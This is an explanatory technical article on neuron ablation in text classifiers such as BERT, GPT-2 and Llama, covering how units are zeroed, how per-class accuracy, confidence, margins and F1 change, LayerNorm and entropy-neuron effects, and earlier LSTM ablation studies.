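# Neuron ablation in text classifiers: finding the units behind each class and reading the drops in accuracy and confidence

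## How neurons are zeroed and each class is scored

Neuron ablation is a way to find which internal parts of a neural network an output depends on. The experimenter overwrites the values of chosen neurons while the network runs, usually with zeros, leaves the trained weights unchanged, and compares the results with the untouched network's. The name comes from the surgical removal of tissue, and Allen Newell brought it to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. With a text classifier, which sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, the experimenter can compare the results for each class. If a news classifier stops recognising sports articles but handles all the others as before, that is a reason to think the zeroed neurons mattered for sports.

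AG-News is a common test dataset of short news items in four classes: World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), its makers took the four largest categories of a corpus of 496,835 articles, kept only titles and descriptions, and drew 30,000 training and 1,900 test items per class. Random guessing would get a quarter of the test items right. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022) reports 94.79% accuracy for a BERT model on a random subset, with most of the confusion between Business and Sci/Tech. Many of the borderline Business items were stories about technology companies, including one on Google's stock-market flotation.

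### From text to label

Nearly all current text classifiers are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from other positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP block, processes each position separately. A layer's output vector at a given position is called the hidden state at that position.

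Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT, an encoder in which attention at every position reaches the words on both sides. Its base version has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. They place a classification token, CLS, in front of every text and use its final hidden state as a summary of the whole text. To turn the summary into a label, they add one layer, a weight matrix with one row per class. For AG-News, the matrix has four rows of 768 weights. Multiplying the matrix by the summary vector gives each class a raw score, its logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The CLS vector is of little use as a summary until the model has trained on labelled examples.

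Classifiers of this kind are still used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for engineers, lists them among the models suited to quick, bounded decisions such as flagging spam. Roitman says specialised models take 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model that writes out an answer typically takes half a second to five seconds.

GPT-2 and Llama are decoders. Attention in a decoder reaches only backwards, so only the last position has access to the entire text. The model's output there is the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To classify with a decoder, the input is set up so that the next token should be a label. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) did this in two ways in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They trained GPT-2 on sequences made of an article, a separator and the article's label, with each label added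 to the vocabulary as a single token. They gave Llama-3.2-3B no extra training, only a prompt with a few labelled examples.

BERT's four class probabilities always add up to one, but a decoder's probability is spread over its full vocabulary. When the decoder is damaged, much of that probability can fall on words that are not labels, so the probability of the right label can drop without any other label's probability rising. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, a study of models that classify speakers as cognitively impaired or not from speech or a transcript. They give the model two lettered options and convert the logits of the two letters into probabilities that add up to one.

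### Two things called a neuron

The 2022 survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any component. By that definition, a layer of BERT base has 768 neurons and each of its attention heads has 64. Most ablation experiments on classifiers use one of two kinds of neuron.

The ablated neuron can be either a hidden-state coordinate or a unit inside an MLP block. A hidden-state coordinate is a single number in the vector that a layer passes on, and Haider and colleagues ablate these. An MLP block expands the hidden state into a wider vector (3,072 numbers in BERT base), applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the original width. Each number in the wide vector is an MLP unit. Zhao and colleagues ablate MLP units, as do Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) in *Decodable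 But Not Detachable*. The latter count 229,376 of them in Llama-3.2-3B.

Zeroing a hidden-state coordinate removes something different from zeroing an MLP unit. Successive layers add to a hidden-state coordinate, so zeroing it at layer 12 discards the contributions of all the layers up to that point. Zeroing an MLP unit removes one contribution from one layer, although the projection spreads that contribution across the whole hidden state. This difference also makes percentages hard to compare between papers. Half of BERT's hidden state at one layer is 384 numbers, while 2% of the MLP units in Llama-3.2-3B is more than 4,500.

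### Why correlation with a class is not enough

Neurons whose values differ between classes are easy to find, but activations alone can't show whether the classification layer relies on them. Suppose coordinate 300 is high on Sports articles and low on the rest. The layer may rely on it, but the weights on that coordinate may also be close to zero, or the coordinate may track something incidental, such as numerals, that is more common in match reports.

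The usual correlational tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information can be extracted from those values, but not that the network uses it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require and, in a synthetic set-up, even a property distributed as random noise. Truong's *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) summarises a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a representation and observed the model's behaviour. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses,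 which interventions must then confirm.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a simple probe could tell from a model's activations which academic subject a question belonged to, with better than 85% accuracy. Yet none of the 939,008 MLP units in three models got more than 60% of its activity from a single subject, and zeroing the units that leaned furthest towards one subject also damaged performance on the others. Similarly, in a study of cognitive impairment, Zhao and colleagues could read the diagnosis from the neurons they had selected more accurately than the models gave it in their answers, but randomly chosen neurons did about as well, so the information was nearly everywhere. Only ablation revealed that influence over the answer was much more concentrated in three of the five models they could test.

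### The procedure, step by step

The experimenter first measures the **baseline**, the unaltered model's scores on each class. The choice of items affects how accuracy can change after ablation. For Llama, Haider and colleagues kept 2,000 items per class that the model had labelled correctly, so baseline accuracy is 1.000 and ablation cannot raise it. For BERT and GPT-2, the baselines include the models' ordinary mistakes, so accuracy can also rise.

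The experimenter next runs the training articles through the model, stores the neuron values for each article, and sorts them by class. Haider and colleagues take the hidden state at the position from which the model predicts the label, which is the CLS position in BERT and the last position in GPT-2 and Llama. Armstrong and colleagues instead average each MLP unit's activation over all positions in the text.

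The experimenter uses these stored values to rank the neurons by their estimated importance for the **target class**, the class that the ablation is meant to impair. Haider and colleagues mainly use a simple method, which ranks neurons by their average absolute value on the target class's articles. This method doesn't compare classes, so a neuron with large values on every kind of article will rank high for all four classes. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), an early application of ablation to language models, used ablation to test the ranking itself, since zeroing neurons from the top of a good ranking should hurt performance more than zeroing them from the bottom.

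The experimenter then chooses how many of the top-ranked neurons to zero. The share ranges from 0.5% of all MLP units in Zhao and colleagues' work to half of a layer's hidden state in the BERT and GPT-2 experiments.

Zeroing neurons takes a few lines of code. Common software libraries let a programmer attach a function, called a forward hook, to any component of a network. Each time data pass through that component, the hook sets the listed values to zero and sends the result to the rest of the network. The weights stay the same, and removing the hook restores the original model.

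Papers also differ in where they apply the hook. Haider and colleagues intervene at one layer and one position. They call the layer penultimate, but their best results across GPT-2's layers came from layer 12 of 12, so they seem to mean the last layer before the output. On a dataset of emotions, zeroing neurons there lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points on the target class and 6 on the others. Zeroing at layers 2 and 3 lowered it by about 70 points on the target class and more than 50 on the others. Armstrong and colleagues zero their chosen units in all layers and at all positions. Zhao and colleagues do the same by default, then repeat the run with zeroing limited to particular stretches of the input to see where the neurons have their effect.

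With the hook in place, the model classifies the test items again. These items should not have been used to rank the neurons. A neuron can rank highly partly because of chance features of the articles used in the ranking, and removing it will look more damaging on those articles than it is. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compute their averages on training data and intervene on test data. Zhao and colleagues evaluate only on speakers whose recordings were not used to select neurons.

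Finally, the experimenter subtracts the baseline scores from the new scores, then repeats the procedure from the ranking step with the next class as the target. AG-News has four classes, so it takes one baseline run and four ablated runs.

### The four changes

Each class has two scores. **Class accuracy**, also called recall, is the share of items in the class that the model labels correctly. **Confidence** is the mean probability that the model gives to the correct class. When the model gives a probability of 0.9, it is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

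Measuring both for the target class, and averaging both over the other classes, yields four changes. Haider and colleagues report these figures for BERT with half of the hidden state zeroed and Sports as the target:

| | Baseline | After zeroing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, accuracy | 0.993 | 0.768 | −0.225 |
| Sports, confidence | 0.988 | 0.329 | −0.659 |
| Other classes, accuracy | 0.933 | 0.937 | +0.004 |
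| Other classes, confidence | 0.910 | 0.833 | −0.077 |

On a test set of 1,900 Sports articles, the drop in accuracy means that about 430 articles lose their correct label. Confidence drops almost three times as far, because an article keeps its label as long as its class has the highest score, even by a small margin. The bottom half of the table shows the **collateral effect** on the other three classes. They keep their accuracy, but the model gives their correct labels noticeably less probability than before.

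Signs and symbols vary from paper to paper. Haider and colleagues subtract the old score from the new, so a loss is negative. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) count losses as positive and subtract the average loss of the other classes from the loss of the target. This gives a single number for precision, which is 0.229 for accuracy in the BERT Sports example. The number is convenient but can mislead, so the four changes are worth reading separately. When Haider and colleagues zeroed Llama's Sports neurons, Sports lost 0.870 and the other classes lost 0.615, a difference of 0.255. By that score the Llama ablation is slightly more precise than the BERT one, even though it severely damaged the classifier's performance on the other classes.

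Even all four together miss some effects. An average over three classes can hide a loss in one of them. If Business drops by 12 points and World and Sports hold steady, the average drop is 4. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this with a damage matrix, which has a row for each ablated domain and a column for each domain tested. Class accuracy also does not show which labels the misclassified items received. If all 430 Sports articles were labeled Business, accuracy on Business would not fall, since it counts only articles that truly belong there. A full table of true against predicted labels would show these errors.

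### The ideal result

Haider and colleagues write down what a perfect ablation would achieve. Call the original model's label for a text *x* M(*x*), the ablated model's label M′(*x*), and the target class *c*. Then

- M′(*x*) ≠ M(*x*) whenever M(*x*) = *c*;
- M′(*x*) = M(*x*) whenever M(*x*) ≠ *c*.

A perfect ablation changes the label of every item that the model used to place in the target class and leaves all other labels unchanged. The definition refers to the model's own labels, whether or not they were right. Accuracy on the target class must therefore fall to zero, because the correctly labelled items all change and the mislabelled ones stay wrong. Accuracy on the other classes cannot fall, and it may rise. For example, if BERT wrongly files a Business story under Sci/Tech, a perfect ablation of Sci/Tech changes that label, and the new one may well be Business, the correct label. A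 similar effect probably explains why zeroing the Sci/Tech neurons in the BERT experiment raised accuracy on the other three classes by 2.6 points.

The definition doesn't include confidence or specify which class the displaced items move to. BERT has no "none of these" label, so it must assign any article it no longer classifies as Sports to one of the other three classes.

### Needed for the class, or specific to it

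A drop in accuracy or confidence on the target class can support two claims. The first is that the class **needs** these neurons, so the model no longer recognises it without them. The second is that the neurons are **specific** to the class, so the model can do without them for the other classes. The target class's accuracy and confidence are evidence for or against the first claim, and the other classes' accuracy and confidence are evidence for or against the second. Antverg and Belinkov insist on specificity. In their work on grammar, a change in the model's output shows only that the model was using the altered neurons for something. A good intervention on tense should turn "sleeps" into "slept" without changing which verb the model chooses.

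Zeroing units can hurt a class even when those units aren't specific to it. Armstrong and colleagues set aside the 0.1% of MLP units with the highest activity across all domains before ranking the rest, because removing such units degrades performance in every domain. An experimenter who zeroed them in a news classifier and checked only Sports would see a steep fall, and could mistake them for units specific to Sports. Armstrong and colleagues did find neurons that were both needed and largely specific when they studied languages instead of academic subjects. They zeroed 2% of the MLP units in Mistral-7B, chosen for Chinese, and measured the increase in the model's error in predicting text, minus the increase from zeroing an equally large random set. The difference was 8.58 nats per token on Chinese and 0.013 on English. Across their three models, damage to the ablated language was at least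 37 times the average damage to the others. For academic subjects, the ratio never exceeded 2.4.

Specificity is hardest to establish with only two classes. Zhao and colleagues point out that any set of neurons that shifts the boundary between two classes will look specific to one of them, because one label gains whatever the other loses. They therefore compare each ablation with ablations of 20 random sets of the same size from the same layers. The problem is smaller with four classes but remains, because items no longer labeled Sports still add to another label's count.

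Both claims concern the whole set of zeroed neurons. Zhao and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that some sets have disproportionate influence, not that any single neuron is indispensable. Even if the drop is small, the classifier may have used the zeroed neurons for that class, because other neurons that carry the same information may have compensated.

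## What zeroing a neuron does to logits, probabilities and accuracy

When a neuron feeds the classification layer directly, zeroing it changes each class's logit by an amount that anyone can work out beforehand. The layer computes the logit of class c as a weighted sum:

z_c = b_c + W_c1 h_1 + W_c2 h_2 + … + W_cd h_d

Here h_j is the value of neuron j on the text being classified, W_cj is the weight from that neuron to class c, b_c is a constant (the bias) that class c receives on every text, and d is the number of neurons. Setting h_j to zero deletes one term and leaves the others alone. The logit therefore changes by exactly

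Δz_c = −W_cj h_j

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a World article, with weights of 0.8 to World, −0.2 to Sports and 0.1 to each of Business and Sci/Tech. Zeroing it lowers the World logit by 2.4, raises the Sports logit by 0.6 and lowers the other two by 0.3 each. World's logit lead over Sports therefore shrinks by 3.0, more than the drop in the World logit.

Zeroing neuron j subtracts h_j W_cj from the logit of class c, so the effect depends on the weight as well as the neuron's value. Ranking neurons by average absolute value, as Haider and colleagues mainly do, ignores W_cj, so a very active neuron can rank first and still matter little to the label. Even large weights have no effect on the probabilities if they are the same for every class, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Zeroing a neuron with a weight of 0.8 to all four classes changes every logit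 by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged, however active the neuron is.

The value h_j also differs from text to text, and so does the effect of removing it. If the neuron above has the value −2 on a Sports article, it lowers the World logit by 1.6, and zeroing it raises the logit by the same amount. Ablating neurons chosen for World can therefore cause World articles to be misclassified and also push Sports articles towards World.

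### Where the formula stops being exact

BERT usually has a pooling layer between the last hidden state and the classification layer. It passes the final hidden state of the classification token through a linear layer and then a tanh function, according to the library description quoted in *BertModel.forward() output caveat removed?*, a Hugging Face forum thread. AllenNLP's documentation for *bert_pooler* describes the same layer. Tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the effect of a removal depends on the starting value. Lowering the input from 1 to 0 takes the output from 0.76 to 0, while lowering it from 3 to 2 takes the output only from 0.995 to 0.964. Each hidden-state coordinate also feeds all 768 pooled numbers. The formula is therefore exact for zeroing a pooled number but only a rough guide for zeroing a hidden-state coordinate.

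GPT-2 has no such layer. When programmers add a classification head to it instead of using label words, the head can be a single linear layer on the last token, as in the source code of vLLM, a library for running language models. But GPT-2 has a normalisation step, LayerNorm, between its last layer and its output. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the hidden state's values from each value, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. Llama uses a similar step without the subtraction. Because of the division, removing one neuron's contribution changes the scale of all the others.

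Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the size of this effect. Write S for the number that LayerNorm divides by before the ablation and S′ for the number afterwards, and let D be the change that the simple formula predicts. Then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

Suppose the World logit is 6 and the neurons contribute 1 of it, so D is −1. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.90 instead of 1. If S/S′ is 1.25, the logit rises by 0.25, even though the neurons supported World. A Sports logit of 2 would then rise to 2.5, so World's lead would shrink from 4 to 3.75. The difference between the two logits therefore shows the loss of support for World, which the World logit alone can hide.

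Rushing and Nanda found such ratios when they ablated attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. They measured S and S′ for one head in the small language model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the right answer. S′ was smaller than S on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from an unrelated text. Across several models, their rough estimate is that LayerNorm made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. These results are for heads, not neurons, but zeroing half of a hidden state before the final LayerNorm may well change the scale more than removing one head does.

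In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in the simple formula, which holds the LayerNorm scale fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, its predictions missed the true direct effect by 49% of that effect's average size. The error fell to zero after the researchers retrained the model to work without LayerNorm.

Leaving bias terms aside, LayerNorm multiplies all the logits of a text by the same positive number. This can raise or lower the model's confidence in its label, but it cannot change the order of the logits. Ablation therefore changes the label only if the removed neurons contributed differently to the logits of different classes.

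If the experimenter zeroes a neuron at layer 3 of 12, the nine later layers compute new values from the altered input, and the formula doesn't account for those changes. Rushing and Nanda give the example of an early component that adds x to a logit and causes a later one to subtract 0.7x. Removing the first component also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They found such compensation in several model families. It was incomplete on average but varied widely between tokens, and on some tokens it exceeded what the ablation had removed. A small drop after an early ablation is therefore weak evidence that the neurons contributed little.

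### From logits to confidence and accuracy

Softmax converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a World article might have the logits World 6, Sports 2, Business 1 and Sci/Tech 1, and an ablation might lower only the World logit.

| Removed from World | World logit | Margin | Probability of World | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
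| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.97 | World |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.92 | World |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 | World |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.61 | World |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | World |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.26 | Sports |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | 0.07 | Sports |

The **margin** is the correct class's logit minus the highest competing logit, here the one for Sports. Lowering the margin by 3.5 halves the probability of World but doesn't change the label. Lowering it by 4.5 flips the label to Sports. Confidence changes continuously with the margin, but accuracy changes only when an article's margin crosses zero.

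Confidence is also an uneven measure of how much the ablation removed. Zeroing the first unit that contributes to the World logit lowers the mean probability by 0.05, and zeroing the fourth lowers it by a further 0.24. When a classifier starts with very high confidence, it can lose a good deal of support for a class before its mean probability falls much.

A class's drop in accuracy depends on how its articles' margins were spread before the ablation. If ten World articles have margins equal to the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and ablation lowers each margin by 3.5, the first three are misclassified and accuracy falls by 30 points. If all ten margins had started at 4, accuracy would not have fallen, but lowering them by 4.5 would have reduced it to zero. Neurons with the same effect on the logits can therefore look irrelevant or indispensable, depending on the original margins. Accuracy can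 also be more sensitive than probability. An article with logits of 2.1, 2, 1 and 1 has a probability of 0.39 for its correct class. Lowering the top logit by 0.2 changes the predicted label but reduces that probability by less than 0.05.

With two classes, a label flips exactly when its probability drops below one half. With four classes, a label can win with slightly more than a quarter of the probability, and with fourteen it can win with a little over 0.07. Accuracy and confidence can therefore diverge further as the number of classes grows. Haider and colleagues report a fourteen-class BERT classifier whose target classes lost 0.786 of confidence and 0.028 of accuracy. A decoder spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary, so it has no comparable minimum, and the right label can be the most likely token at a probability of 0.05.

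Drops in accuracy also do not add up across neurons the way drops in logits do. Suppose two neurons each contribute 2.5 to World's logit of 6. If either one is zeroed, the classifier still predicts World, with a probability of 0.72. If both are zeroed, the logit falls to 1 and the classifier predicts another class. The neurons contribute separately to the logit, but from accuracy alone they look like backups for each other.

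### Gains, collapses and shifted boundaries

Accuracy on a class can rise when the experimenter ablates neurons that support a rival class. For example, the Business article wrongly filed under Sci/Tech might have logits of 3 for Business, 3.5 for Sci/Tech and 0 for the other two classes. If ablating Sci/Tech neurons lowers the Sci/Tech logit to 1.5, Business has the highest score and its probability rises from 0.36 to 0.76, although its own logit stays at 3. If a classifier labeled 90 of 100 Business articles correctly and the ablation corrected six of the ten errors in this way, accuracy on Business would rise to 96%.

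In an encoder classifier, the class probabilities add up to one, so an ablation that only lowers the target class's logit must raise confidence on the other classes. If that confidence falls instead, the ablation must also have lowered the other classes' own logits, raised the target's logit on their articles, or flattened the whole distribution. Confidence on the other classes fell in Haider and colleagues' BERT experiment on Sports, so the neurons zeroed there did more than support Sports.

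Severe ablation can produce a **default class**, which the damaged model assigns to nearly everything. With a linear classification layer, zeroing every neuron leaves only the biases. If World's bias is the largest, even by 0.1, every article gets the label World. Accuracy is then 100% on World and zero on the other three classes.

A partial collapse is easier to misread. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 articles correctly in each class, and zeroing neurons chosen for Sports reduces this to 10 for Sports, 60 for Business and 63 for Sci/Tech, while World rises to 99. Sports has lost 85 points and the other classes 21 on average, which can make the effect look fairly selective. That average combines losses of 35 and 32 with World's gain of 4. If most of the newly misclassified articles are labeled World, the model is more likely defaulting to World whenever it has too little information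 to choose a class. Repeating the ablation with each class as the target helps test this explanation. If zeroing neurons chosen for Business and for Sci/Tech also sends articles to World, the model defaults to World when damaged, whichever class was the target.

Something comparable may happen in decoders. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that as the language model Pythia-410M becomes less certain, its output tends to move closer to the token frequencies in its training text. They also found neurons in the last MLP block that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. They did not study classification, but if ablation makes a prompted classifier less certain, a label that is a common word could gain probability for reasons unrelated to the article.

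With only two classes, almost any disturbance looks class-specific. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the positive and negative logits, and the classifier predicts "positive" when the positive logit is larger. Suppose the difference, positive minus negative, is 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5 on five positive reviews, and 0.4, −0.3, −1, −1.5 and −2 on five negative ones. The classifier gets four right in each group. If an ablation lowers all ten differences by 1.2, the classifier gets two of the positive reviews right and all five of the negative ones, as if the ablation had hit neurons for positive sentiment.

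However, the subtraction was the same for every review. A neuron whose value is 2 on all texts, and whose weight to "positive" exceeds its weight to "negative" by 0.6, would produce this result when zeroed. Because its value never varies, it carries no information about sentiment and only helps set the point at which the classifier switches from one answer to the other.

### What recall leaves out

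Class accuracy, or recall, does not register **false positives**, articles from elsewhere that the classifier puts into a class by mistake. Precision does: it is the share of the articles given a label that deserve it. F1 combines the two measures. If TP is the number of articles correctly given a label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have received it and did not, then

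- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose each class has 100 articles, and the classifier labels 95 of them correctly and wrongly gives each label to 5 articles from other classes. Suppose also that ablating the Sports neurons makes it label 55 more Sports articles as Business and changes no other predictions.

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
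| Sports before | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sports after | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Business before | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Business after | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Recall for Business looks fine, although more than a third of the articles now labelled Business are about something else. If all the newly lost articles in the partial collapse described above went to World, World's recall rose from 0.95 to 0.99 while its F1 dropped from 0.95 to about 0.55.

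F1 can also overstate collateral damage. The classifier has to assign the lost Sports articles to other classes, which lowers those classes' precision even when the ablation works perfectly. If all 95 correctly labelled Sports articles were spread evenly over the other three classes, F1 on those classes would drop from 0.95 to roughly 0.82 without any of their own articles changing label. Recall is therefore better for checking whether the other classes still work, though F1 is useful for judging whether someone using the classifier can still rely on their labels.

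The confusion matrix, a table of true classes against assigned labels, contains both measures and shows which labels the newly misclassified Sports articles received. If most of them are assigned to the class that other evidence shows is most similar to Sports, the model has probably lost the information that distinguished Sports but kept the rest. If they are spread over all the classes, that suggests the model retains little usable information about them. If they go to the same class whichever neurons the experimenter zeroes, the likely explanation is that the model has a default class.

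The margin shows changes too small to flip a label, and it does not flatten out near a probability of one as confidence does. In the worked example, each unit removed from World lowered the margin by one, while the drop in probability ranged from 0.05 to 0.24. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) pairs a logit difference with a measure of changed decisions to find where a model keeps the information it uses to state its confidence in words. The experimenters replaced the internal values at single token positions with averages, then recorded the change in the logit difference and how often the first token of the answer changed, over 400 trials per layer and position. A classifier experiment can do the same with the mean margin and accuracy. LayerNorm stretches or shrinks margins along with the logits, so changes in margin size are comparable between runs only if the scale stayed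 about the same. The margin's sign does not depend on the scale.

### Neurons that change confidence and keep the label

Some neurons act almost entirely through that scale. Halving all four logits in the worked example gives 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which keeps World in first place but lowers its probability from 0.97 to 0.77. A neuron could cause this by making the hidden state larger in a direction that the output layer ignores. LayerNorm would then divide everything by a larger number, and all the logits would shrink together. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares the result to raising the softmax temperature, which users of language models do to make outputs more varied.

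Researchers call these entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when it is concentrated on one. The name comes from 2024 work on GPT-2 by Gurnee and colleagues. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), they saw that the neurons influenced this spread but hardly affected the order of the tokens. Stolfo and colleagues, who worked out how the neurons do this, searched the last layer's MLP for units with large outgoing weights but a nearly equal effect on every token's logit. Training normally penalises large weights, so large weights that survive and seem to do nothing suggest that the unit works indirectly.

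To test this, they ablated each unit twice, setting it to its average value rather than zero. In one run, LayerNorm could adjust its scale as usual. In the other, they held the scale at its original value, which left only the unit's direct effect on the logits. They measured each effect as the change in the model's prediction error over 25,600 tokens of web text. For 100 randomly chosen units, the two runs gave about the same result. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effect was much smaller with the scale held fixed. The share of the effect that went through LayerNorm was around 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models, so the mechanism explains much less of these units' effect in those models.

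GPT-2 Small's output matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and only about a dozen of the 768 independent directions have no noticeable effect on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dozen. A four-class head has only four rows of weights, so it can respond to at most four independent directions. With a hidden state of 768 numbers, at least 764 directions therefore have no direct effect on any class. Stolfo and colleagues studied only next-token prediction in decoders, so whether fine-tuned classifiers use these directions is an open question.

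One of the six neurons in GPT-2 Small lowers the model's confidence in its predictions. Stolfo and colleagues tested it on passages that repeat themselves, where the model becomes very confident about the next token. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, entropy dropped by as much as 70%. On ordinary web text containing a repeated phrase, it dropped by up to 20%. The neuron makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the loss when the model is confident and wrong. Ablating it therefore makes the model more confident, although an experimenter would expect removing a useful neuron to have the opposite effect.

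Prompted classifiers often run on models that have been further trained to follow instructions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after this training and found largely the same entropy neurons in both. An experimenter should therefore expect to find these neurons in either version, and any differences in confidence between the two must come from something else.

Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism most directly by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced its varying scale with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement so that it kept working. The same three neurons stood out in GPT-2 Medium before and after. In the original model, ablating all three lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither. A comparison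 model given the same amount of fine-tuning but with its LayerNorms intact showed a weaker effect than the original. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for some of the loss, but only removing LayerNorm brought the effect to zero. The pattern does not hold in GPT-2 XL, where ablating the top three neurons moved confidence in the opposite direction.

In class ablation, a change in confidence with steady accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with the classes, even if it looks class-specific. If an entropy neuron is more active on Sports articles, ablating it changes confidence on Sports the most, although the neuron does nothing to separate Sports from World. Holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value during the ablation would reveal this. Rushing and Nanda suggest doing so to keep the model closer to its normal state. If the change disappears under the fixed scale, it came from the spread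 of the logits. Otherwise, it came from the neurons' effect on particular classes or, if the ablation was early, from the layers in between.

### Reading the four changes together

Most patterns of change in accuracy and confidence have more than one possible cause. In the table below, "steady" means the change is no larger than zeroing random sets of the same number of neurons would produce, and "others" means the average over the other classes.

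| Target accuracy | Target confidence | Others' accuracy | Others' confidence | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | steady | steady | The classifier does not use the neurons; or they affect all classes equally; or other components compensate |
| steady | falls | steady | steady or rises | The neurons support the target class, but its margins were wide enough to absorb the loss |
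| steady | falls | steady | falls | All logits moved closer together; or there is general damage that the margins can still absorb; or, in a decoder, probability went to tokens that are not labels |
| steady | rises | steady | rises | All logits moved further apart, for instance because the set included entropy neurons |
| falls | falls | steady | steady or rises | The class needs the neurons and they are largely specific to it; or gains and losses among the other classes cancel out |
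| falls | falls | steady | falls | The class needs the neurons, but they also support other classes, which had wider margins |
| falls | falls | rises | rises | The target class no longer takes the others' articles; or one of the others has become the default class; or, with two classes, the boundary has moved |
| falls | falls | falls | falls | The classes share the neurons; or there is general damage, possibly with a collapse onto one of the other classes |
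| rises | rises | falls | falls | The target has become the default class; or the neurons were lowering its logit; or, with two classes, the boundary has moved the other way |

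## Ablation experiments on recurrent and image networks

Researchers developed the practice of zeroing neurons and scoring each class separately on networks older than the transformer. Some were recurrent networks, which read a text one word or character at a time and update a hidden state at each step. Others were image classifiers built from convolutional filters, each of which responds to one small pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. In image work, a "unit" usually means a filter's whole output, so ablating one unit zeroes an entire map of values.

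### An LSTM tested label by label

In *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, Xin, Lin and Yu (2019) used a procedure very close to the modern one. Their network was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent design, with only 50 neurons in its hidden state. They trained it to find names in CoNLL-2003, a news dataset, by giving every word one of nine labels. B-LOC marks the first word of a place name and I-LOC any later word in it. People (PER), organisations (ORG) and miscellaneous names (MISC) have the same pair of labels, and O marks words outside any name. The network reached an F1 score of 86.4, against 89.5 for a more elaborate model built with the same toolkit. The simple design helped with this analysis because a single layer of weights connects the 50 neurons to the nine labels, so W_cj h_j is the exact contribution of neuron j to the logit of label c.

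To rank the neurons for label c, they took each neuron's mean contribution to c on the words where the network predicted c, and subtracted its mean contribution to c on all other words:

s_cj = mean(W_cj h_j, where the prediction is c) − mean(W_cj h_j, where it is not)

They call this the neuron's sensitivity to the label. A neuron that adds 2 to the B-LOC logit on every word scores zero, because the subtraction cancels anything constant. Neuron 10 scored 1.05 for B-MISC and no more than 0.18 for any other label. Neuron 17 scored 1.17 for B-LOC and 1.29 for I-MISC, and neuron 7 never scored above 0.10. The formula considers only one label at a time, so a neuron that raises B-LOC and I-LOC equally can rank high for both, although removing it would not affect the choice between them.

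They computed the sensitivities on the development set, then zeroed neurons one after another on the test set, starting with the most sensitive. They repeated this with separate rankings for B-PER, B-MISC, B-LOC and I-ORG, and reported results for the first half of each ranking. Each time, accuracy on the chosen label fell much faster than accuracy on the others. Comparing labels across rankings gives better evidence than a single steep fall would. If B-MISC were simply the most fragile label, its accuracy would also have fallen fastest under the B-PER ranking, but B-PER's did.

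Overall accuracy hardly changed, but it depends little on any one name class, since most words in a news story belong to no name and are tagged O. If 4% of the words were B-LOC, getting all of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 4 points. Still, neuron 27, the second in B-MISC's order, had a sensitivity of 1.35 to O and only 1.29 to B-MISC. Zeroing it must have reduced the support for O as well, but O presumably had wide enough margins that few of its predictions changed.

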